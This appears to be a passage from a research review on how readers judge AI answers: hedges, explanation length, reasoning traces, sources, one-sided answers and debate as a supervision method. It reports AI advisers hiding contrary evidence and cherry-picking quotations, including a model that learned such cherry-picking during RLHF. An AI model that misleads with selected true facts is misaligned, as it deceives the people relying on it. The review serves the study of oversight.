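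Whether it is a mistake to rely on confident wording depends on how well the wording predicts correctness (its cue validity). Zhou and colleagues had nine models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answer four-option questions, mostly with prompts that asked them to express their certainty or explain their reasoning. Answers with an expression of certainty were correct 53% of the time, and those with a hedge 32% of the time. The wording therefore helped predict correctness, but a reader who trusted every confident answer would have been wrong nearly half the time. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) studied models' explanations of whether political statements were true. They found only a weak correlation between the assertiveness people perceived in an explanation and an estimate of the model's internal certainty.

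Human preferences may be one reason why models seldom hedge. Zhou and colleagues examined datasets of the kind used for RLHF, in which people had chosen between two texts. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. This difference is small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, since the study compared existing texts. Explicit expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so people favoured plain statements over hedges but did not favour explicit certainty. A reward model trained on these datasets also scored hedged openings lowest. A model that learns to avoid hedges will produce mostly plain statements, which people read as confident.

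### What hedging costs

People rely less on hedged answers, so hedging correct answers makes people less willing to accept them too. To illustrate this trade-off with the rates from the experiment with capitals, suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and people rely on 90% of the unhedged answers and 10% of the hedged ones.

| Answers that carry a hedge | Correct answers relied on (of 80) | Wrong answers relied on (of 20) |
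|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 |
| All | 8 | 2 |
| 15 of the wrong ones and 8 of the correct ones | about 66 | 6 |

If every answer carries a hedge, people avoid relying on 16 wrong answers but have to check an additional 64 correct ones. That might be worthwhile for doses of medicine, but probably not for pub quiz answers. If the hedges fall mostly on wrong answers, people avoid relying on 12 wrong ones and make about 6 unnecessary checks. As with polish, the benefit depends on how well the cue predicts whether an answer is correct. Real readers would also adapt, and would probably soon ignore hedges that appeared on every answer.

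Zhou and colleagues studied how people adapt over 50 rounds of the same kind of question, this time with full answers and feedback after each round. Participants won a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking the answer up instead. Each of three versions of the game had 25 new participants. In one version, the agent hedged its wrong answers and sounded confident about its correct ones. Participants in that version made the right decision 97% of the time.

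In another version, the agent sounded confident about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on such answers 73% of the time. They made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, even though the wording was fully reliable by then. In the remaining version, the agent hedged five correct answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones. Someone who always followed the wording would have scored 75% in the early rounds of either version. Needless hedging therefore did more harm in the early rounds, but the harm from misplaced confidence lasted longer. The groups were small. The researchers also excluded the worst-scoring 20% of participants to filter out people who weren't trying, so ordinary users may learn more slowly.

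Microsoft suggests first-person hedges in its design guidance, citing the experiment by Kim and colleagues. It adds that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

To put hedges mostly on wrong answers, a developer needs some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. One possible sign is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with people's estimates of the chance that an answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions and the model's answers, usually with explanations.

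The researchers call the difference in discrimination between model and people the *discrimination gap*, and measure it by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The *calibration gap* is the corresponding difference in how well confidence agrees with actual accuracy. For this they sort the estimates into bands and compute

calibration error = Σ (share of estimates in the band) × |mean confidence in the band − share of correct answers in the band|

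If people say 90% for a group of answers and only 60% of those answers are correct, that group has an error of 0.30. A lower error is better.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, people with default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, people with matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, model's probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
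| Calibration error, people with default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people with matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

With the models' default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers, but this may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-4o mini, for instance, answered 85% of a large sample of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident here even if its style had no effect on them. This can't be the whole explanation, because people were also overconfident about PaLM 2's answers, and PaLM 2 was right about half the time in both the full question set and the selection. The objection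 applies less to the discrimination gap, since AUC does not depend on the share of correct answers.

To test matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence closely followed the wording. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's probability, which for GPT-3.5 meant "not sure" up to 0.65 and "sure" above 0.75. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, and for GPT-4o mini people's calibration error fell below the model's own.

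The researchers got these results by discarding data after collecting it, and no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. Participants therefore had no chance to learn to trust such a system's hedges or to grow tired of them. The researchers also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new questions. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error was 0.20, still better than with default explanations.

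A more basic problem is that the hedged explanations also differed in content. The prompt asked the model to explain why it was not sure, and the model sometimes gave bad reasons for doubt. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. Its short hedged explanation confused this with their velocities before the collision, then named a different option as correct. A reader who lost confidence may have reacted to the contradiction rather than the hedge.

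A supplementary experiment with 81 people came closer to a proper rewriting test. Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 the default explanation and told them to rewrite it with more or less certainty. In the carts example, the physics stayed almost word for word the same. After the same filtering, people's AUC was 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2, similar to or better than in the main experiment. The similar results suggest that people relied mostly on the expressions of certainty.

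Matched wording helped participants tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, but it did not help them answer the questions themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and these answers were no more accurate with matched wording. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who chose a different answer from the model's were correct 33% of the time, while the model was correct on 39% of the same questions.

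### Length

Steyvers and colleagues varied length in the same experiment. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, about 9 words long, gave the answer and the degree of certainty without reasons. People were least confident in answers with no explanation, more confident with a short one, and most confident with a long one. Their AUC did not improve, at 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

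People thus became more willing to believe every answer, which is consistent with a lower acceptance threshold. It is less clear that they were responding to length itself, because the longer versions also contained more reasons, and the evidence was strongest for the step from no reasons to a few. Testing length alone would require padding an explanation with words that add nothing, or shortening it without losing any of its argument.

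In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues suggest that the relation between length and error detection is not a straight line. They gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from a standard test of critical thinking, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion that GPT-5 had produced in August 2025. In seven of the 15, the researchers planted an error by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact. Participants judged whether each response was correct. The researchers then sorted the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length and estimated how often people accepted them:

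| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Wrong responses accepted | 76% | 46% | 69% |

On these estimates, people could not tell correct short responses from wrong ones at all, and they did best with medium-length responses. Friedman and colleagues see a possible "sweet spot" at medium length, but the evidence is weak. They did not lengthen or shorten any response, and each of the three length groups had only two or three wrong responses. A single response with an obvious error could have produced the medium-length advantage. The confidence intervals for wrong responses also overlap, running from 29% to 64% for medium-length responses and from 51% to 83% for long ones. The planted errors were also unusual, because a careful reader could detect them just by noticing that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning.

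Hosking and colleagues found a different pattern in outputs generated without special instructions. Crowdworkers marked factual errors least often in outputs of medium length and more often in both short and long ones. Without error labels for each length, we can't tell whether the medium outputs contained fewer errors or crowdworkers missed more of them. The study by Friedman and colleagues doesn't really contradict the finding that confidence rises with length, because its range of lengths starts at 42 words, above the median for the short explanations in the earlier experiment. Also, one of these two studies measured confidence and the other measured verdicts.

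Only Friedman and colleagues tested answers from a model from 2025 or later, and their study does not repeat any of the earlier experiments. The results on assertive tone, hedges and matched wording all date from 2023 and 2024. The results on hedges are the most likely to hold for newer models, because Zhou and colleagues used scripted replies, and "I'm not sure, but" means much the same whichever model writes it. But people who have since used chatbots for years may read such phrases differently. Figures that depend on the model, such as the error rate of its confident answers or the quality of its internal probabilities, need to be measured again for each new model. As models improve, their remaining errors will probably be on questions that are harder for people to check than the trivia and school subjects used in much of this research.

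## Experiments on explanations, reasoning traces and sources

AI systems usually add reasons, working or links to sources to their answers, and readers can use this material to check them. A reader may see that a line of a calculation is wrong, or that a linked page contradicts the claim beside it. But the material can also simply make readers more confident, as longer explanations did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Other experiments have compared several kinds of supporting material to see whether any helps people find errors.

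### How much an explanation can tell a reader

How useful a convincing explanation is to a reader depends on its cue validity, as with any other feature of an answer. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct. If 90% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, then seeing one raises the chance that the answer is correct only to 63%. If just 40% of the wrong answers come with one, the chance rises to 77%. So explanations are useful to the extent that the model produces convincing ones less often for wrong answers than for correct ones.

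A fluent model may not find wrong answers much harder to explain than correct ones. When it misremembers a fact, it will usually argue from the same false belief, so its explanation agrees with its wrong answer. If the model writes the explanation after the answer, its task is to defend that answer, right or wrong.

An explanation from the same model can still expose an error. The explanation for a wrong answer may contain a contradiction, or a step, such as a line of algebra, that the reader can check and see is false. In the case where 40% of wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, an unconvincing one lowers the chance that the answer is correct to 20%.

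### Explanations compared with passages from Wikipedia

For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half of the claims were false. Each crowdworker judged 20 claims in one of five conditions, with 16 people per condition. One group saw only the claim. The other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) with its verdict, both the passages and the explanation, or a pair of ChatGPT arguments for and against the claim.

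ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows how often participants were right on those claims and on the rest, including participants who never saw ChatGPT's verdicts.

| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

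Overall, people did about as well with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and with explanations they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But they followed wrong explanations 65% of the time, and adding the passages to the explanation did not significantly reduce that rate.

People accepted fewer of ChatGPT's errors when they saw arguments for both sides. But they made more mistakes on claims where the ordinary explanation would have led them to the right verdict, because ChatGPT could also argue well for the wrong side. For example, when asked to support a claim that a baseball manager ranked third in all-time wins, it simply asserted that he did, although he ranked fifth. Based on the figures in the table, one-sided explanations give better overall accuracy than paired arguments whenever the model is right more than 60% of the time. A more accurate model would therefore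 make one-sided explanations look better still, even if people kept accepting 65% of its errors.

When participants rejected a wrong explanation, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Some people who read paired arguments also noticed that both supported the same verdict, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, which would leave readers with fewer clues to the remaining errors.

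### Sources and inconsistencies

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested more directly which parts of an answer affect how much people rely on it. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants took inconsistencies as a sign that an answer was unreliable, and looked for sources to check the details.

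The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine that uses language models. Each reply gave a correct or incorrect answer, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Every participant saw replies of each kind.

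Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. In signal detection terms, the effect of sources is consistent with better discrimination between correct and incorrect answers, whereas explanations at least partly lowered the threshold for accepting an answer. Both explanations and sources made participants more confident in their own final answer and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

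A source can help where an explanation does not because it comes from outside the model, so it doesn't necessarily repeat the model's mistake. It helps only if it is relevant and the reader opens it. An unopened link is just a surface feature, like the number of citations in an answer, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rarely opened the sources.

People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. But Kim and colleagues used inconsistencies that had arisen naturally in the models' replies rather than inserting them at random, so the inconsistent explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. For instance, they may have accompanied questions on which people already had doubts.

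### Reasoning traces and paired arguments

Before they answer, many recent models write a long *reasoning trace* in which they try out steps and sometimes correct themselves. Some developers show users the trace, and others show only a summary. Researchers have found that a trace can be a poor guide to what the model computed, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

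*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared reasoning traces with other explanations in a setting where people could hardly check the answers. High school graduates judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose traces are public. Each participant saw eight answers, four correct and four wrong, and earned three dollars plus 25 cents for every correct verdict.

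The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o mini, an after-the-fact explanation of why the answer was correct, or paired arguments for and against it. Another DeepSeek model wrote the explanations and the paired arguments. In the table, d' is calculated from the two acceptance rates.

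| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Explanation of why it is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and after-the-fact explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only paired arguments help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Only the after-the-fact explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about 4 percentage points. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people discriminated about as well with traces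 as with paired arguments. The main difference was that people who saw traces had a lower threshold for accepting answers. They accepted 64.5% of all answers, compared with 57.3% both for people who saw paired arguments and for those who saw only the answer.

The researchers' own measure of *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, shows the same pattern. It was 47.3% with no explanation and lower with every kind of explanation, down to 40.9% with paired arguments.

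Most of these differences could also be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 7 points, even before accounting for the same people judging several answers. False acceptance was 7.3 points lower with paired arguments. They are still the most promising format in the table for avoiding false acceptance, and this agrees with the 2023 result. But this experiment does not establish that they work better than traces.

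It is also unclear why paired arguments would help, since they could be twice as long as the one-sided explanation and openly suggested that the answer might be wrong. In a sample item with a correct answer, the argument against it listed mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without evidence that the model had made them. Readers may notice when an argument has so little support. If so, paired arguments would work because correct answers are hard for the model to argue against.

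After each verdict, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the after-the-fact explanations but only 56.5% of the traces, even though only the traces were written while the model was working towards the answer. When participants found a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they did not, they had accepted it 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Feeling that they understood was therefore a poor sign that their verdict was right, though participants may also have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

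A larger, preregistered experiment gives clearer evidence on summaries. In *Understanding How Large Language Model Reasoning Traces Influence Performance and Metacognition* (Fernandes, 2026), 559 people solved ten problems like those in the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer, some saw the full reasoning trace first, and some saw a summary of the trace beside the answer. Summaries made people trust the system and enjoy using it more, but did not change their performance compared with seeing the answer alone.

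In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online fact-checking study with 68 participants, both correct reasoning and wording that expressed certainty raised trust. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but these formats led them to flag correct reasoning as wrong more often, and a plain step-by-step trace helped them more with checking. A developer who chose a format by user ratings might therefore pick one that makes errors harder to judge.

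### Explanations of predictions

In all these experiments except the one on sources, someone with enough knowledge could in principle find the error in the explanation itself. This is often impossible with predictions. An argument that a student will pass because they work hard and rarely miss class can be sound, and the student may still fail.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 320 people. Participants read a short table of facts about a student or an adult, then decided whether the student had passed a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw a written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

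The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase seemed to come from wrong predictions, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations raise reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. More persuasive language did not increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to drop again with the extreme version. The researchers suspect that people found the extreme explanations unconvincing, perhaps because of their exaggerated language.

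Unlike these GPT-4o explanations, the ones MIT Media Lab researchers tested were deliberately deceptive. In their study, deceptive explanations increased people's belief in misinformation more than a bare label of true or false did.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found a similar pattern with two model judges in place of people. Written explanations of energy forecasts did not improve the judges' accuracy on any of five tasks. When estimating how far off a forecast was, for example, the judges were right 41.7% of the time with the underlying figures alone and 39.2% with an explanation added. A comparison with uninformative text suggested that extra text raised the judges' confidence regardless of its content. The explanations also seemed to make the judges less likely to flag forecasts based on abnormal data, where a warning would have been most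 useful.

### Error verifiability

An explanation can raise confidence and accuracy for reasons unrelated to its quality, so Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose measuring its usefulness directly. They define *error verifiability* as how well a model's justification helps an evaluator judge whether the answer is correct. They count any reasoning or explanation the user can see as a justification.

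To measure it, they collect two verdicts on every answer, one from the question and answer alone and one with the justification included. They sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is correct and whether the verdict without the justification was right. In each group they calculate v, the share of verdicts with the justification that are right. Balanced verifiability is the plain average:

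v_bal = ¼ [v(wrong answer, first accepted) + v(wrong, first rejected) + v(correct, first rejected) + v(correct, first accepted)]

Because the weights are equal, an evaluator can't score well just by trusting a model that is usually right. An evaluator who accepts every answer gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, so their v_bal is 0.5. An evaluator who never changes a verdict in response to a justification gets 0, 1, 0 and 1, which also gives 0.5. A score of 1 means that every verdict made with the justification is right.

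A score above 0.5 does not mean that the justifications reduced false acceptance. Take the evaluator from the earlier invented example, who accepts 48 of 60 correct answers and 12 of 40 wrong ones without any justification:

| Answers | First verdict | Number | Right verdicts with the justification | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 12 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 28 | 21 | 0.75 |
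| Correct | Rejected | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Correct | Accepted | 48 | 48 | 1.00 |

Here v_bal is about 0.69. Accuracy rises from 76% to 81%, but the false acceptance rate also rises, from 30% to 40%. Anyone who mainly wants to catch errors should look at the two groups of wrong answers separately.

Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as judges, after checking them against 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-style mathematics problems. In the settings the researchers chose, agreement between students and judges was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Moderate" would be a fairer description of this agreement than "high", the word they use. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

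The researchers then compared seven models on five sets of mathematical and factual questions. The most accurate models tended to be among the least verifiable, mainly because judges accepted more of their wrong answers. The researchers also followed two models through training. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 points, while v_bal hardly changed. For one of the models, Tulu 3.1, training on human preferences made justifications less effective at exposing errors in school arithmetic. Among wrong answers that judges would have accepted without a justification, the share they rejected after reading one fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers more fluent, which removes clues to the error.

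Another possible explanation is that a more accurate model no longer makes the easy mistakes, so its remaining errors tend to be on harder questions, where judges would struggle however the model wrote. Sorting answers by the first verdict only roughly corrects for this. A fairer test would compare different models' justifications for the same wrong answer.

The results on improving verifiability are less open to this objection, because the researchers kept each answer fixed and rewrote only its justification. Changing the style did not reliably help. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language all lowered v_bal on school arithmetic, by up to 0.08, and had small, mixed effects on harder mathematics. Adding hedges to the answers the model was least confident in usually raised v_bal by less than 0.02, and hedging every answer worked about as well. Steyvers and colleagues had found that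 matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people, but they used human evaluators and measured confidence differently.

Adding information did help in *reflect-and-rephrase*, where a model compares the response with several alternative responses to the same question and rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. On mathematics, this raised v_bal for every model tested, mostly by helping judges reject wrong answers. It did not work consistently on factual questions, perhaps because the same false belief can appear in every response, whereas calculation errors tend to differ.

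For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the justification and mark the doubtful ones. Verifiability then improved for all three models they tested. But this requires a checker with more knowledge than the model that produced the answer, and a developer with such a checker could often use it to correct the answer instead.

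## One-sided answers made of true statements: theory and experiments

A *one-sided answer* contains only true statements, chosen so that the reader draws a false conclusion. A stronger model that checks each claim, like the one Zhu and colleagues used, can only find false claims, so it would miss such an answer.

Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car is reliable, and its gearbox has failed twice in the past year. The answer "It has had one owner, passed its inspection in March and has new tyres" is one-sided if all three statements are true. If the car has had three owners, the answer contains a fabrication, which the buyer could discover from the registration papers. "It's in pretty good shape" is vague and gives the buyer nothing to check. An honest summary might also leave out details such as the tyres, but it would mention the gearbox, so its reader would reach roughly the same conclusion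 as someone who had seen the full record.

A buyer who checked every statement in the one-sided answer would find them all true and would probably trust the answer more. To find the problem, the buyer has to look for what the answer leaves out, by reading the car's service record or asking someone who has read it. Selecting facts changes an answer's content, so it isn't strictly a surface feature. But accurate quotations and figures can act as surface features because they make an answer look well supported. Wen and colleagues report that a model learned to cherry-pick quotations during RLHF.

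### What a selection of facts is worth

Suppose the odds that a claim is true are even to begin with, and ten independent facts bear on it. Four of them each double the odds and six each halve them. Someone who knows all ten facts should calculate

odds = 1 × 2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/4

which is a probability of 20%. If a writer shows only the four favourable facts, a reader who takes them at face value gets odds of 2⁴, or 16 to 1, which is 94%. Every statement shown is true, and the reader's arithmetic is right too. The mistake is to treat the four facts as if they had turned up by chance.

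A reader who knows that the writer picked the best four of ten should reason differently. For a fact to double or halve the odds in this way, it must come out favourable two times in three if the claim is true and one time in three if it is false. Four favourable facts then reveal only that at least four of the ten were favourable. Let K be the number of favourable facts:

P(K ≥ 4 if true) / P(K ≥ 4 if false) = 0.980 / 0.441 ≈ 2.2

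So the selected facts raise the odds only to about 2.2 to 1, or 69%. The reader's conclusion depends heavily on what they assume about the selection:

| What the reader assumes about the four favourable facts | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| They are a random selection | 94% |
| They are the best four of ten | 69% |
| They are the best four of 20 | 52% |
| They are all the favourable facts among ten | 20% |

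A writer with 20 facts to choose from can nearly always find four that support a claim, true or false, so finding four is almost no evidence that the claim is true. A language model that can search a long document or the web has far more facts to choose from.

### Whether readers treat silence as bad news

The last row of the table corresponds to a well-known argument in economics, which Paul Milgrom set out in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose a product has a quality from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and its seller can prove the quality or stay silent but can't lie. If buyers assume that silent sellers have the average quality of 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by speaking up. The silent sellers then average 2, so those with a 3 speak up as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also speak up. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so a fully sceptical buyer assumes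 that a silent seller's product has the lowest quality.

In the same way, if a reader knows that a writer had ten facts, could have shown any of them, and showed only four, the reader should assume that the other six are unfavourable. This argument doesn't fully apply to AI answers. The reader seldom knows how many relevant facts the model had, and an answer may omit something because it is short or because the model lacked the information. A reader who treated every omission as a sign of unfavourable facts would reject many honest summaries.

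In practice, people tend not to be sceptical enough about missing information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game between senders, who had private information, and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld unless they got repeated feedback. People who use AI systems rarely get such feedback about what an answer left out.

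A one-sided answer withholds information, as a silent seller does, but it also uses true statements to create a false impression. Todd Rogers and colleagues call this *paltering* in *Artful Paltering* (2017). Across several experiments, they found that it was common in negotiations and that many negotiators preferred it to outright lying. People who paltered stressed that they had told the truth, but the people they misled felt deceived when they found out, and the palterers' reputations suffered. The paper doesn't report a false acceptance rate for AI answers.

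### One adviser with real quotations

AI researchers have come closer to measuring such a rate while studying how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. In a setup called *consultancy*, a judge chooses between two answers to a question about a text the judge hasn't read. An adviser who has read the text argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

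*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories so that judges couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Software marked genuine quotations, so the judges knew which words came from the story. When human advisers, mostly university debaters, argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. In 52% of the cases where judges chose wrongly, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

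GPT-4 was much worse at this than the human advisers. Judges accepted its wrong answers only 13% of the time, but they rejected 26% of its correct ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could often catch GPT-4 in a clumsy lie but never got such a clear signal from an honest adviser. GPT-4 also repeated itself and quoted less than half as much of the story per round as human advisers did.

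A newer model did better as a dishonest adviser. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies. In 74% of these errors, the judge couldn't extract the key evidence, typically because the adviser quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that refuted it. Judges went along with an adviser despite having seen no plausible evidence in only 14% of the errors. When no contrary evidence appeared, judges couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or there was none.

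As advisers became more persuasive, model judges became less accurate, mainly because the advisers got better at defending wrong answers. Taking a majority vote over several judgements by the same model didn't help, presumably because the model lacked the same passage each time. Pooling the verdicts of several people did improve accuracy.

These advisers' quotations were genuine, but the arguments around them could contain false claims, so their answers were not strictly made of true statements. Khan and colleagues partly separated the effects of quotations and arguments in tests with model judges. The judges were most accurate when advisers could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Much of the misleading effect therefore seems to have come from the arguments.

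### What an opponent adds

One remedy is *debate*, in which a second adviser argues for the other answer and has an incentive to mention what the first left out. The table shows the judges' accuracy.

| Advisers | Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
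| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The opponent helped in three of the four rows. With GPT-4 as the adviser it made no detectable difference, which isn't surprising, since GPT-4 was bad at both hiding evidence and finding evidence against its opponent. The ten-point advantage with human advisers is barely statistically significant, and the researchers introduced the single-adviser condition partway through the study, so the mix of participants differed between conditions. Khan and colleagues' result with people is stronger, because debate was ahead whether judges could question the advisers or only read a finished transcript.

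Earlier experiments had found no benefit from opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer with quotations from the story. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could search the story. With the story alone, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong option. They were right 72% to 74% of the time when they also saw quotations for both answers, but only 68% to 72% when the arguments were added. Workers who saw the arguments were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each additional quotation beside it.

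The lack of replies could have been the reason, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. The judges chose correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time with only the story and the quotations. The difference was not statistically significant. Under scoring that encouraged judges to abstain if unsure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%.

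These results don't really conflict with the later ones, because the baselines were different. Michael and Khan and their colleagues compared debate with a single adviser, who could hide evidence. In the 2022 experiments, judges saw quotations for both answers even without the arguments, so they already had much of what an opponent would provide.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) supports this reading. It includes a condition in which the judge hears an adviser for each answer but neither adviser replies to the other:

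| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| One for each answer, no replies | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, nearly all of the benefit came from hearing the other side. On hard questions, debate added another 3.7 points, but judges were about as accurate after one round as after two, so it isn't clear that the replies caused the gain.

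Adding an opponent who is limited to the same space as the first adviser protects readers from being badly misled, but it can also make the evidence look more balanced than it is. In the example of the ten facts, if the opponent shows four of the six unfavourable facts, the two selections cancel out and the odds return to even. The reader's estimate of 50% is much closer to the correct 20% than 94% was, but the reader now thinks the question is open when the full evidence points fairly clearly one way. The same would happen to a true claim with six facts for it and four against.

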